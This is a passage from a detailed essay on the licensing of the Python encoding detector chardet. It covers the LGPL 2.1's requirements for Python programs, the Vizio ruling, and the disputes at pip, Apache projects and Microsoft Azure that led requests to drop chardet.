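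This freedom lets companies withhold some improvements from the library's authors. Under the MPL, a company could write an improved detector for, say, Vietnamese in a new file, have the existing code call it, and keep the new file closed. The MPL would cover that file only if it contained some of the original code. Under the LGPL, a company that distributed the same improvement as part of the library would have to share it.

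### What chardet inherited, and what a new port could change

Chardet inherited copyleft from Mozilla, but not the LGPL in particular. Anyone who ported the detector without special permission had to use at least one of Mozilla's three licences, all of which require people who distribute changes to share them. Pilgrim then edited the notice, leaving only the LGPL. "Bound to the LGPL" is therefore an accurate description of the Python code that everyone after Pilgrim received, but not of Mozilla's terms.

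Blanchard was right in 2021 that he couldn't relicense chardet on his own, although he was mistaken to describe Mozilla's code as simply LGPL. He had received Pilgrim's translation under the LGPL alone. He couldn't restore the MPL option by putting Mozilla's old notice back in the Python files, because Netscape's permission covered only Netscape's share of them.

A programmer could have avoided Pilgrim's terms by translating Mozilla's C++ into Python without copying from chardet. The work would have been manageable, since many of the lines in version 1.0 are large frequency tables. Keeping all three licences would have been better than using the MPL alone, because GPL projects could still have used the new port. Apache projects could have bundled it in compiled form, and developers of single-file programs would have had simpler conditions to meet.

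Python programmers who only wanted a detector under the MPL already had cChardet. It was less convenient than a pure Python library because it contains compiled code, which needs a separate build for each kind of processor and operating system. For instance, IBM's package is a build for Linux on IBM's Power processors.

A new port under the MPL would not have helped anyone who needed a permissive licence, because the MPL is also copyleft and some companies avoid copyleft of any strength. For the same reason, the port still could not have gone into Python's standard library.

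## What does the LGPL require of a Python program that uses chardet?

The LGPL allows closed-source programs to use chardet, and most of its conditions apply only to people who distribute a copy of chardet. They must pass on the licence and chardet's source code, and make sure the recipient can run the program with a modified chardet. In Python this usually takes almost no effort, because chardet is kept as readable source in its own folder. It takes more work when a developer packs everything into one executable.

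### The clauses

SPDX, a public catalogue of software licences, has the full text of version 2.1 under *GNU Lesser General Public License v2.1 only*. Section 0 limits the licence to copying, distribution and modification, so running a program that uses the library carries no conditions. The licence covers the program's output only if it contains part of the library, so it does not cover chardet's identification of a page's encoding as windows-1251.

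Section 2 covers modified versions of the library. If a programmer improves chardet's detection of Greek and publishes the result, the new version must still be a library, and each changed file needs a prominent notice with the date of the change. The programmer must license the whole modified library to everyone under the LGPL, at no charge for the licence. If the library relies on a function or table from the application, it must still work, as far as possible, when the application doesn't supply one. These conditions apply to distribution, so a programmer who keeps the improved version private has none of these duties.

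Section 5 deals with programs that contain no code from the library but need it to run. The licence's term for such a program is a "work that uses the Library". The program by itself falls outside the licence, but linking it with the library creates an executable that contains parts of the library, and the licence covers that executable.

Section 6 then removes most of the consequences. As an exception to the earlier sections, it lets the developer distribute the combined program "under terms of your choice" on these conditions:

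- The terms must let customers modify the program for their own use. They must also allow reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from its finished form, so that customers can debug their modifications.
- Each copy needs a prominent notice that the program uses the library and that the LGPL covers the library, along with the text of the licence. If the program displays copyright notices while it runs, the library's notice has to be among them.
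- The developer must either supply the library's source, together with what the user needs to rebuild the program around a modified version, or have the program use a replaceable copy that is already on the user's computer.

The first condition requires only that the program's terms let customers modify the binary, since that is what they receive, according to a reply on a mailing list of the FSFE, the Free Software Foundation's European sister organisation. The condition is easy to misread as a duty to publish the program's source. Some closed licences forbid customers to modify even the binary, and a developer who uses an LGPL library has to remove such a ban.

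Under section 8, a distributor who breaks the conditions loses the right to distribute the library. People who have already received copies from that distributor keep their rights as long as they comply.

### Linking in C and importing in Python

The Free Software Foundation published version 2.1 of the LGPL in 1999, mainly with C libraries in mind. A C compiler turns each source file into an object file of machine code, and a linker joins the object files and libraries into an executable. Static linking copies the library's code into the executable, while dynamic linking leaves it in a separate file that the operating system loads when the program starts.

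A user who wants to change the library only has to replace one file if it is linked dynamically, but if it is linked statically, the user has to link the program again, which requires the application's object files. In its FAQ, quoted in a post in the Qt Forum's *Static builds and LGPL again, providing object files instead of open source*, the Foundation therefore asks developers who link statically to provide the application in object form, though "not necessarily source".

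When a Python program reaches the line `import chardet`, the interpreter searches a list of folders for chardet and runs the code it finds there, with no linker involved. A user who edits the files in chardet's folder gets the modified version the next time the program runs. An ordinary Python program therefore serves the purpose of section 6 without the developer doing anything.

The wording still fits Python badly. Section 5 has detailed rules for header files, which C libraries use to declare their functions and Python doesn't have. The licence is also written for developers who link a program before distributing it. In Python, the user's interpreter combines the application and chardet in memory each time the program runs. One could therefore argue that the developer never distributes a combined work, and that section 6 never applies.

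The nearest official guidance is about Java, where programs also import libraries from separate files. In July 2003 a Slashdot story claimed that David Turner of the Free Software Foundation had said the LGPL did not work as intended for Java. Turner replied by explaining section 6 of the licence. Blue Sky on Mars' *LGPL answers from the FSF* (2003) summarises his explanation, which is that developers should get the licence terms right, keep the library in a separate JAR (a Java archive file) that users can replace, and make the library's source available. Turner said a separate file was the easiest way to comply, but not the only one.

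Turner later gave a fuller statement in *The LGPL and Java* (2004), which holds that the LGPL works as intended "with all known programming languages" and that Java is not a special case. Applications that import an LGPL library don't have to adopt the LGPL, but their terms must let users modify the library and reverse engineer the application to debug those changes. If a user's modified library no longer works with the application, that is the user's problem. A developer has to include the library's source only when shipping the library, not when users obtain it themselves.

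Chardet's folder corresponds to the JAR, so most of this carries over to Python directly. The comparison is weaker on whether importing a library makes the application a derivative work. The Foundation holds that even dynamic linking creates a single work derived from both programs, and the LGPL's preamble states the same view. For Java, Turner points to compilation, when the compiler checks the application's calls against the library. Python makes no such check before the program runs, so a developer can write and publish a script that imports chardet without having chardet installed.

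Turner cites no court decision to support the Foundation's position. The Foundation wrote the licence, which gives its reading some weight, but it doesn't own chardet's copyright and can't decide how a court would read the licence. Behlendorf (2004), in *Regarding Java and the LGPL*, welcomed the Foundation's statement on behalf of the Apache Software Foundation but asked for further clarification.

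### A web service

If the developer runs the price-comparison application as a website, with chardet decoding shop pages on the servers, the LGPL doesn't require the developer to supply anything. Visitors receive web pages but no copy of chardet, and section 0 of the licence doesn't restrict running a program. The developer could even improve chardet's detection and keep the improvement secret.

This changes if a customer wants to run the service on its own machines. The developer might then send a container image, a file that holds the application and everything it needs, including chardet. Sending the image distributes chardet, so the developer has the same duties as for any other package that contains a copy of it.

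### An application that lets pip fetch chardet

When pip fetches chardet from the package index, the application's developer isn't distributing it and so doesn't have to supply chardet's source. Turner confirms the same for Java applications whose users obtain the library themselves.

Any further obligations for the developer depend on the unsettled question about importing. If the application on its own is a "work that uses the Library", section 5 puts it outside the licence and the developer has no further obligations. In the Foundation's view, section 6 still governs the application's terms, so a closed application can't come with a blanket ban on reverse engineering.

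In practice, the two readings differ by a few lines in an application's licence and documentation. An application under MIT or Apache 2.0 already grants every permission section 6 requires. The developer of a closed application can add an exception to its licence's ban on reverse engineering and state in the documentation that the program uses chardet under the LGPL. That satisfies both readings, so few developers have a reason to find out which one is correct.

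### A package that vendors chardet

A package that includes chardet's files distributes chardet, so its developer must keep the copyright and licence notices in those files, add a copy of the LGPL, and state prominently that the package includes chardet. The terms for the rest of the package must allow modification and reverse engineering. The developer must also provide chardet's source, but copying the Python files as they are does this, because those files are the source. The user can replace chardet by replacing its folder.

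Under section 0 of the LGPL, a library's source includes the scripts that control its installation. Developers who vendor chardet often copy only the code folder and leave out chardet's installation script. This is probably harmless, since their own package's installer does the same job and anyone can read that too. A cautious developer can include the original script anyway.

A developer who vendors chardet can also modify it without thinking of the change as a modification. Moving chardet inside the package may mean changing some of its import lines. Section 2 then requires a dated notice in each changed file, and those files stay under the LGPL. The package's other files keep their own licence.

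If the package is itself a library, as requests is, section 7 also applies. It lets a developer combine LGPL code with other code in one library, as long as the LGPL part also comes in uncombined form and a notice explains where to find it. The rule makes sense for C, where a developer can merge the object files of two libraries into one archive. In a Python package, chardet's folder is arguably already the uncombined form, so the notice only has to point to it.

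### A closed program in a single file

A packing tool typically compiles the application and its libraries to bytecode and bundles them with a Python interpreter in one executable. This is the closest Python comes to static linking. The user sees a single file, with no separate library folder to replace.

Berlin-Taylor asked whether the whole file must then be under the LGPL. The licence doesn't require this. Section 5 ends by stating that the licence covers an executable containing the library, but Section 6 allows the developer to distribute that executable under other terms, so the price-comparison application can stay closed.

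The developer does have to make it possible to rebuild the program with a modified chardet. Section 6 offers five ways to do so:

| Section 6 option | What it asks for | How the developer could do it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The library's source and the application as object code or source, supplied with the program | Ship an archive with chardet's source, the application's bytecode and the packing script |
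| (b) | A shared library mechanism that uses a copy already on the user's computer | Leave chardet out of the executable and import an installed copy |
| (c) | A written offer of the same materials, valid for at least three years, at no more than the cost of supplying them | Put the offer in the documentation and keep the archive |
| (d) | Equivalent access to the materials, if users download the program | Put the archive next to the program on the download page |
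| (e) | A check that the user already has the materials | Use it for a known customer, such as a company that received the archive with an earlier copy |

Option (d) is the simplest for a program that people download. Option (b) gives up the single file, which was probably the reason for packing the program.

On a strict reading of section 6, the archive should also include the Python interpreter and the packing tool. The section requires any data and utility programs that the user needs to reproduce the executable, except tools that normally come with the operating system, such as a compiler. The exception doesn't apply to a tool that accompanies the executable. The packed program includes a Python interpreter, so the interpreter isn't exempt even on systems that normally come with Python. The interpreter and the packing tool are usually free to download and redistribute, so including them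 just takes up some disk space.

It is less certain that bytecode counts as object code. The LGPL doesn't define the term, and its drafters were thinking of machine code from a C compiler. But bytecode has the same role. It is the compiled form in which the program runs, and a user can combine it with a changed chardet without seeing the application's source, so a court would probably accept it as object code. Some developers worry about supplying bytecode because it is easy to turn back into readable Python, but every copy of their executable already contains the same bytecode.

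If the application also bundles a commercial library whose licence forbids handing over the materials needed to rebuild the program, the developer can't satisfy both licences. Section 6 prohibits the developer from distributing the two libraries together in one executable.

### A device that refuses modified software

Some devices run only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The owner could get chardet's source, change it and rebuild the application, but the device would still not run the new version. The LGPL's preamble promises users "the freedom and the wherewithal" to run a program with a modified library, but no clause mentions signatures or keys.

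A California court considered a similar question after the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, sued the television manufacturer Vizio in October 2021 over programs under the GPL and the LGPL. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), an order dated 23 December, Judge Sandy Leal of Orange County Superior Court held that GPL version 2 and LGPL 2.1 don't require Vizio to let users reinstall modified software on its televisions while ensuring that the televisions keep working. In her reading, the licences entitle people to obtain the source, change it and use it in other applications. She reasoned that the drafters could easily have added a reinstallation rule but did not.

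In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the Software Freedom Conservancy treats the ruling as irrelevant and denies ever having claimed that a device must keep working properly after a user changes the software. It still expects manufacturers to provide the scripts they used to install the GPL and LGPL programs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the Conservancy's long-standing position more broadly, as including an implied duty to provide installation keys.

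The order doesn't settle whether a manufacturer must allow a modified version to run with reduced features. In *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, Corbet (2026) thinks the court would probably have rejected that duty too. He adds that the GNU project itself criticises locked devices but doesn't claim they violate GPL version 2.

The judge gave less reasoning for the LGPL than for the GPL. She treated the two licences together and relied mostly on their shared definition of source code. She did not analyse section 6 of the LGPL, which has no counterpart in the GPL and refers to producing "a modified executable". But section 6 requires the materials to build that executable and contains nothing about making the original device accept it. A closer reading would therefore probably lead to the same result, although a county trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

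Even with the order, a manufacturer that puts the packed price-comparison application on a locked device would have to provide the notice, the licence text, chardet's source and the materials needed to rebuild the application. According to *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026), the Conservancy separately accuses Vizio of withholding the object code that users need to relink the LGPL programs. That complaint concerns the same duty as the archive for a single-file program.

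Version 3 of the GPL added explicit rules against locking certain devices, and version 3 of the LGPL builds on it. Chardet's licence is "version 2.1 or later", which lets whoever receives the code choose the version, so a manufacturer that wants to lock its device can still choose 2.1.

### The argument on pip's tracker

Pip is under the MIT licence, and in April 2021 it contained a copy of chardet. That month, uranusjr (2021) suggested in *Migrate network stack away from requests?* that pip replace requests, partly because some people thought that including chardet made pip's own licence ambiguous or even invalid. On 4 June a commenter called zander replied that the problem was a misunderstanding.

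Zander argued that the LGPL forbids developers from obstructing anyone who wants to replace a library, but doesn't oblige them to help. It is enough that users can download chardet, change it and repeat the developer's build steps. Zander pointed to Qt, a set of LGPL libraries for building graphical programs, which many applications under other licences include. The developer would have a problem with the licence only if the build system were secret or the hardware rejected unsigned programs.

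To comply with the LGPL, pip's maintainers had little to do beyond keeping the notices and including the licence text. Pip consists of Python source that anyone can read, change and run, and its MIT licence allows modification and reverse engineering. The LGPL doesn't invalidate the MIT licence on pip's own code, and chardet's files remain under their own licence within the package.

The argument was too lenient, though, as a general account of the LGPL. A distributor must include notices and a copy of the licence, and must supply source in one of the ways the licence lists. Version 2.1 does not list linking to somebody else's GitHub page. The developer of a closed-source single-file program must also supply the application in object form, because outsiders can't repeat the build steps without the code. On two other points, zander was too strict. The build tools must be available to users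 but can be closed source, and the Vizio order has since contradicted the claim about locked hardware.

uranusjr, one of pip's maintainers, accepted that there was a case for zander's view but did not want to depend on it. None of the maintainers could take on a lawsuit, and without somebody willing to protect pip from liability, uranusjr saw no reason to run the risk. Zander asked who would sue, since only a copyright owner could and nobody could find the original author.

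That was weak reassurance even in 2021, because Pilgrim was only one of several copyright holders. He also reappeared in 2026. People who hold no copyright may be able to sue too. In the Vizio case, the Conservancy is suing as a buyer of televisions and argues that the licence is a contract whose benefits extend to buyers like itself. The law firm Baker Botts wrote in 2026 that the court had found this question unsettled and that a trial was due in August. If the Conservancy's argument succeeds, a user who contributed no code to chardet might be able to demand its source from a distributor.

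Jarek Potiuk, who had helped with Berlin-Taylor's change to requests, misread the LGPL when he wrote in the same exchange that it forbids packing software into a single binary unless the developer releases the code they added. Section 6 and the Free Software Foundation's FAQ both allow the developer to provide object code instead of source. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Presence of source code licensed under an incompatible license*, a reviewer who was not a developer raised a similar worry, asking whether a project under Apache 2.0 could include chardet in a binary. The Apache licence permits modification and doesn't prohibit reverse engineering, so the project can use it for its own code and meet section 6 for chardet.

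Potiuk argued more convincingly that the Apache Software Foundation avoids required LGPL dependencies because they burden companies that repackage its software. A company that receives pip or an Apache project under a permissive licence may assume that everything inside has the same terms. If it builds a closed executable, it must provide notices and rebuild materials for a library it may not know is there. These duties are modest, but someone has to find chardet, read its licence and prepare these materials for each release.

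Another pip maintainer, pfmoore, asked both sides to stop. Any switch away from requests would be a choice, not a licence requirement, pfmoore wrote, but the repeated arguments about licensing had become a reason to switch.

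## Who objected to depending on chardet, and on what grounds?

A user of a Microsoft library, the Apache Software Foundation, pip's maintainers and people who wanted chardet in Python's standard library all objected to its licence. Apache and the Python Software Foundation had policies that kept LGPL code out, while the Microsoft user and pip's maintainers worried about what the licence might require. None of them showed that the LGPL forbade what they were doing. The two foundations could have changed their policies or made exceptions, but only the copyright holders could have changed the licence.

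### A complaint to Microsoft

Microsoft publishes Python libraries for Azure Storage, its online file storage service. In October 2018 a user complained on GitHub that one of them, azure-storage-blob, brought in LGPL code. Lightrun's *Azure Storage Python Introduces Viral LGPL Dependencies* (2018) reproduces the exchange.

The user had installed the library and then listed the 19 packages in the environment. Five were from Microsoft's Azure family, and chardet 3.0.4 was among the rest. Microsoft's library required requests, which required chardet. The user objected that the LGPL "infects" any program that uses the Azure library, and that Microsoft's documentation didn't mention the licence.

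The claim about infection was wrong, since an application that uses chardet can stay closed-source. Critics usually apply the word "viral" to the GPL. The complaint about documentation was fair. Microsoft's library was under MIT, and pip installs dependencies without requiring anyone to approve their licences, so a developer who read only the MIT licence had no reason to suspect that pip would also install an LGPL library.

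The user had found they could avoid chardet by installing the Azure library without its dependencies, adding all the dependencies except chardet by hand and putting a dummy module in chardet's place, but didn't consider this a good solution. The list of dependencies would also need checking at every upgrade, since a new version of any package could change it.

One commenter, illfang, accepted the maintainers' position but asked them to add a notice about the LGPL. A Microsoft maintainer promised to raise this with the company's legal team. Debian's copy of the source, from a snapshot dated 9 November 2018, already includes the resulting *NOTICE*. In it, Microsoft states that it neither modifies nor distributes the dependencies, so users alone are responsible for complying with their licences. The notice links to the file that lists the direct dependencies, and names chardet and its licence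 in a separate sentence because chardet comes through requests and so isn't on that list.

Microsoft's position was sound regarding its own duties, because it never shipped chardet. With the notice, it left compliance to customers who bundled the library into a product for sale. The user cited no breach of the licence and no company rule against LGPL code. The complaint was precautionary, and a notice was a proportionate response.

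### Apache's three categories

The Apache Software Foundation is a non-profit organisation that oversees many open-source projects, and it has a written policy on other people's code. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF 3rd Party License Policy*, an acceptable licence must qualify as open source and must not, in practice, add significant restrictions to those in the Apache License 2.0. The policy sorts licences into three categories:

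| Category | Examples | What an Apache project may do with the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 | Include it, with any credit the licence asks for |
| B | MPL 1.1, MPL 2.0 | Include it in compiled form, with a prominent label |
| X | GPL, LGPL | Not distribute it, but rely on it for optional features |

Category X includes licences that ban commercial use, a licence that requires the software to be used for good and not evil, and the original Netscape Public License, which gave Netscape privileges that nobody else had. The LGPL and the GPL are also in Category X, under the heading "Places restrictions on larger works".

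That heading explains why Apache treats the LGPL more strictly than the MPL, although both are copyleft. The LGPL sets a few terms for the program that uses the library, such as allowing reverse engineering, while the MPL sets none. The LGPL's terms are minor, but Apache's own licence has none like them.

An Apache project that receives code under several licences may choose the one in the best category. This is why Solr could ship the Java port of Mozilla's detector, while no Apache project could ship chardet.

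The policy describes Apache's aim as to be a "universal donor", meaning that anyone should be able to put Apache software into anything. It repeats several times that users should not be surprised. A category B library needs a label where people will read it while learning about the product, such as in the README. An LGPL library three steps down a chain of dependencies is the kind of surprise the policy is meant to prevent.

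Potiuk sat on the management committee of Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data-processing jobs. In the discussion on pip's tracker, he wrote that the Apache licence itself didn't rule out LGPL dependencies. He said the Foundation had chosen to avoid them because it didn't want to limit its commercial users, and that other organisations could reasonably decide differently.

### Required and optional dependencies

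Apache allows a project to rely on a category X library if only an optional feature needs it. The project must then tell users how to get and install the library themselves. A feature counts as optional if most users would want the product without it, so it isn't enough that the library can technically be removed.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Ramblings of an ASF VP of Legal Affairs* argues that using a library for a core function, in a way that is hard to undo, is very different from offering an optional plugin that connects to another product. The plugin is acceptable even if the other product is proprietary, because a company that dislikes that product's licence can leave the plugin out and still have working software.

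Airflow's developers knew this rule well. While Airflow was in Apache's incubator for new projects, installing it also installed unidecode, a GPL library, through another dependency. Airflow didn't distribute unidecode, but some people at Apache were still uneasy, and Airflow had to resolve the matter before it could become a full project. One of its developers proposed changing the intermediate library so that it could use a different package instead. In a 2020 discussion of GPL dependencies, Potiuk correctly said that the policy allowed a project to depend on such code if it did not redistribute the code and needed it only for an optional feature.

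Even so, Airflow relied heavily on requests, which required chardet. A project's own dependency list shows requests, which is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a developer has to check the dependencies of requests to find chardet's LGPL licence.

### The question to Apache's lawyers

According to Potiuk, the discussion started with Apache Liminal, a smaller project that uses Airflow. Someone then submitted question LEGAL-572 to the Apache Software Foundation's legal affairs committee, noting that an Apache project may have chardet as an optional dependency and asking whether it may also "depend unconditionally" on it. The writer had been told that the policy's section on prohibited licences covered this, but thought that it contradicted the section on optional features.

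The wording could be read to allow even a required dependency on chardet. The section on prohibited licences bans only distribution, and it adds that a project can rely on a component whose terms do not affect the licensing of the Apache product. Airflow did not distribute chardet, because pip fetched it, and chardet's licence did not change Airflow's.

The section on optional features, however, supports a stricter reading. It permits reliance on prohibited components if only optional features need them, and this permission would have little point if projects could rely on anything they didn't ship. The stricter reading also fits the policy's purpose better. A company that wants to sell a packaged copy of Airflow has to ship everything Airflow requires, including chardet, even though Apache never shipped chardet itself.

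The committee's record lists the question as closed. Potiuk said the outcome was the stricter reading, which allowed an Apache release to have LGPL software as an optional dependency but not a mandatory one. He estimated that about 50 Apache projects would have to remove requests.

That was a large consequence for a library that many of those projects hardly used, but the projects weren't all in the same position. In *Migrate to the next version of Python `requests` when released*, Potiuk told Liminal's developers that Apache should not release software with a mandatory LGPL dependency. Apache Beam, which processes large data sets, got the same warning, and its entry in the Apache Software Foundation's issue tracker is labelled P1 priority. In *Migrate to the next version of Python requests when released*, Potiuk told the developers of Apache Superset, a tool for charts and dashboards, that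 their case was "not as bad" because Superset seemed to need requests only for some optional extras.

Removing requests would have meant rewriting the code that called it, and many other libraries would still have pulled it in as a dependency. Airflow's developers instead tried the easier solution of persuading the requests maintainers to replace chardet. One of them, Berlin-Taylor, wrote the proposed change. In it, he conceded that chardet was "fine for requests itself" but said it was a problem for downstream projects that packed everything into one binary, as docker-compose did.

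In May 2021 the requests maintainers were still unwilling, and Potiuk described a fallback in uranusjr's thread on pip. The affected projects would jointly maintain a copy of requests without chardet. After each requests release, they would apply Berlin-Taylor's change semi-automatically and publish the result under a name such as "requests-non-lgpl". They would also have to copy every library that used requests and point it to the new package, or ask that library's maintainers to switch. Potiuk admitted this would be a lot of hassle but offered to lead the work.

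The plan shows how much work it takes to remove a transitive dependency from outside. One change in requests could fix the problem for all 50 projects, but without it, the plan would have meant maintaining a second version of a good part of Python's web libraries.

### Was Apache's policy reasonable?

Zander, who had defended the LGPL on pip's tracker, also attacked the reasoning behind Apache's rule. In zander's view, the rule protected companies that improve chardet, ship the improved version and refuse to share their changes. Zander thought this hardly ever happened, since most companies don't redistribute the software they build and those that do rarely alter a library like chardet. Projects were therefore asking volunteers to give up their chosen licence for the benefit of companies that did not intend to contribute anything back.

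The first half of that argument is too narrow, because a company that ships an unmodified chardet inside a closed product also has duties under the LGPL. Companies do redistribute Apache software in products, so Apache's concern was realistic.

The second half is a disagreement about values. Copyleft requires companies to give something in return for the code, while Apache sets only the light conditions of its own licence. Potiuk replied that he wasn't claiming Apache's way was better. But the policy still affected people outside Apache, because the simplest way to comply was to get the requests maintainers to change their library for everyone.

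Requests also depended on certifi, a collection of certificates for checking that a website is genuine. Certifi is under MPL 2.0, so a company that bundles requests still receives some copyleft code after chardet is removed. Apache accepted this because the MPL is in category B. The dispute was about the LGPL's effect on the surrounding program, not about removing all copyleft code.

The current Apache Software Foundation policy keeps both the ban on distributing category X code and the exception for optional features.

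### Allura's workaround

Developers of Apache Allura, a program for hosting software projects, found chardet independently in March 2021 when they ran liccheck, a tool that compares each installed package's licence with a list of approved ones. Their list included several spellings of the BSD, Apache, MIT and Python licences. Apache Allura's *review licenses of python dependencies* (2021) records that the tool examined 94 packages, passed 81 and flagged 13.

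Most of the 13 were false alarms. The tool compares licence names, so it flagged packages under permissive licences such as ISC and the Zope Public License because nobody had put those on the list. It also flagged one under the Python Software Foundation's licence, which the developers had approved under a slightly different name. Only two of the packages, chardet and a test runner called nose, were under the LGPL.

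Allura depended on chardet indirectly, through pysolr, which connects to the Solr search server, and requests-oauthlib, which handles logins through other websites. Both libraries needed requests, which needed chardet. Allura's developers could not drop chardet without dropping both libraries or interfering with requests.

By 3 May, developer Dave Brondsema had changed Allura so that it could run and pass its tests without chardet installed, but the changes interfered with requests. The team closed the ticket two days later, before Brondsema added a link to LEGAL-572. When requests 2.26.0 removed the chardet requirement that summer, Brondsema opened a new ticket to undo the changes. Apache Allura's *Upgrade requests. and more* (2021) calls them "some crazy hacks".

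The workaround met the policy's requirement in substance, because a company could now ship a working copy of Allura without chardet. It used the same idea as the Azure user's dummy module and shared its weakness of depending on the internals of a library someone else maintained.

### Pip and its other reasons for leaving requests

Unlike Microsoft and the Apache projects, pip shipped a copy of chardet in its own package, so the LGPL's conditions applied to pip itself. Those conditions were easy to meet, and pip had no policy against LGPL code. The maintainers' only remaining concern was a possible lawsuit, however unlikely.

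The thread about Berlin-Taylor's change to requests prompted uranusjr to propose the move in April 2021, so pip's concern came partly from Apache's. Paul Moore, posting as pfmoore, objected to the sudden urgency. He wrote that the licence question had existed for years and seemed urgent only "because we just noticed it".

Uranusjr called licensing the most problematic part but gave a technical reason as well. Requests was mature and put stability first, so it was slow to adopt new features such as HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, and asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a reply. Pip had long had no alternative, because only requests supported Python 2.7. Now that pip needed Python 3.6 or later, its maintainers could choose from several libraries:

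| Library | Size with its dependencies | Needed chardet |
|---|---|---|
| requests | 597 KB | Yes |
| aiohttp | 1,122 KB | Yes |
| httpx | 272 KB | No |
| urllib3 | 153 KB | No |

Size mattered because every pip download would include the chosen library. Switching to httpx would have reduced pip's package to 78% of its size, and switching to aiohttp would have increased it to 134%. Aiohttp was the first choice of another maintainer, pradyunsg, but it also depended on chardet, so switching to it would not have resolved the licence question.

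Pfmoore preferred httpx. A urllib3 developer offered to help pip move to that library, which pip already contained because requests was built on it. Either move would have taken work. Requests automatically picked up certificate and proxy settings, and pip also used its system for logins and for adding new kinds of connection. Using urllib3 alone would have meant writing all of that again. Asynchronous code would also have been a problem because one part of pip treated a remote file as if it were on the local disk, and Python's ordinary file operations can't wait asynchronously for a reply.

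Pip could also edit its own copy of requests, an option the Apache projects lacked. On 4 June pradyunsg suggested switching that copy to charset_normalizer, the MIT-licensed detector. Potiuk answered that the change already worked and that his group had tested it heavily.

The requests maintainers soon made the switch. Pradyunsg then asked whether anyone still cared about leaving requests, since licensing was no longer a problem and the library was now under the Python Software Foundation. He later closed the proposal as unlikely to happen. Requests still lacked support for HTTP/2 and asynchronous code, so the technical reasons alone had not been enough to justify the work. Licensing had evidently been a major reason for the proposal, even though leaving was never legally necessary.

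### What Python asks of new code

The standard library has stricter entry conditions than any of the projects above. According to the Python Software Foundation's licence FAQ, anyone who contributes code to Python must choose either the Academic Free License 2.1 or Apache 2.0 as the initial licence and sign a contributor agreement.

The initial licence gives the Foundation most of its rights in the code, including the right to use any patents the contributor holds. The agreement adds the right to distribute the code under another licence, so the Foundation can release all of Python under its own. Contributors keep their copyright and can license the same code to other people on any terms they like. If they wrote the code as part of a job, the employer should sign.

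Some developers found this baffling. In *Licensing contributions* (2010), a discussion on one of Python's mailing lists, anatoly techtonik asked why the MIT and BSD licences weren't good enough. Someone replied that the two accepted licences include a patent clause that MIT and BSD lack. Michael Foord, a core developer, added that the Foundation has to know it has the right to redistribute and relicense all of Python.

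Python already had a milder form of chardet's licensing problem, which gave its developers good reason not to take on another. Foord explained that several companies had owned parts of Python's source code at various times, and that this still limited how the Foundation could word Python's licence. Another participant wrote that simplifying the licence would require the agreement of all the rights-holders, and that some were unwilling.

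The rule excludes far more than the LGPL. Meeker notes that the list also omits MIT and 0BSD, which Blanchard later gave to version 7, though she thinks it would make sense if such permissive licences were no obstacle. Even the Python Software Foundation's own licence isn't acceptable for a contribution, because it lacks the patent clause.

This is Python's own policy, since the LGPL doesn't forbid Python to ship chardet in a separate folder, as pip did. According to the FAQ, companies may include Python in closed products if they keep the copyright notices and add the licence texts. But if Python had included chardet, they would also have had to meet the LGPL's conditions for that one module.

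Chardet's maintainers also had no legal power to satisfy the policy, though the Foundation could have waived it. According to the FAQ, a programmer can change code's licence later to prepare it for Python, as long as all its copyright holders agree. The maintainers could not agree on behalf of Netscape, Mozilla and Pilgrim, and they couldn't sign a contributor agreement for code they didn't own.

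### Did the LGPL keep chardet out?

Chardet's licence probably kept it out of the standard library. Corbet reprints a 2021 remark by Blanchard that adding chardet had been discussed but "was deemed impossible" because nobody could change the licence. Blanchard said this almost five years before the rewrite, when he had no disputed release to defend. The remark is consistent with his later account of van Rossum's question in 2015 and with the Foundation's written rule.

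The account rests mainly on Blanchard's word. Meeker also writes that the 2015 effort failed because of the LGPL, but she wrote after the 2026 dispute began and doesn't cite a statement from van Rossum. Kladaric dates Blanchard's aim of relicensing chardet for the standard library to 2014, a year before van Rossum's question. If that is right, Blanchard already knew the licence was an obstacle when van Rossum asked.

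Some arguments against including an encoding detector didn't concern the licence. When Python's developers discussed adding one to the standard library in April 2008, Martin von Löwis asked what a project would gain from having chardet there and whether another algorithm would work as well. Reedy (2008), in *Encoding detection in the standard library?*, replied that encoding detection has no correct algorithm, only competing heuristics. Reedy wanted such modules to stay on the package index until one had proved the best and had community support.

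By 2015 this objection was weaker, because nearly everyone who installed requests also got chardet. It was still reasonable, since detectors improve as their statistics improve, and a standard library module normally gets new features only in a new feature release of Python. A permissive licence would have removed the obstacle that stopped the 2015 discussion, but it would not have guaranteed chardet a place in the standard library.

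### Did the LGPL keep requests out?

Corbet writes that chardet's licence also prevented some other modules that use it from entering the standard library, but he does not name them. The records from 2013 and 2015 give other reasons for leaving out Requests, the obvious candidate.

In November 2013, a programmer asked on a Python mailing list whether anyone had proposed adding requests to the standard library, after struggling for hours with Python's built-in web module and then getting requests to work in five minutes. Python's developers had already discussed the idea at their summit that year. They were open to adding requests, or something like it, but only if it fully supported asyncio, Python's new system for asynchronous code. Nick Coghlan, a core developer, expected the standard library to gain a new implementation that followed the style of requests and met this condition.

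Barry Warsaw, another core developer, was willing to add requests to Python 3.4. He wanted it to stop carrying its own copies of chardet and urllib3, and to make it easy to use the operating system's certificates. He concluded that both libraries would then probably have to go into the standard library too. Nobody in the discussion replied that chardet's licence made this impossible. Either they didn't know about the licence or they saw no need to raise it while the technical objections were unresolved.

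The same happened at the summit of April 2015. As Edge reports, Reitz not only named chardet as a dependency that would have to move with requests but recommended it for the standard library in its own right. The recorded objections were about other things:

- **Speed of releases.** The requests team had sometimes published a security fix within 12 hours. Python's schedule would have made that difficult or impossible, and one participant did not want to update Python just to get a new version of requests.
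- **Old versions of Python.** Some, such as Python 2.7, no longer accepted new features. Coghlan argued that nobody can keep network software secure under such a rule.
- **Certificates.** Requests shipped a carefully maintained set of its own, while Python used the operating system's. Reitz thought that relying on the system's set would probably make requests less secure.
- **Asyncio.** Requests still didn't support it. Alex Gaynor wondered how anyone could consider it for the standard library without that support.

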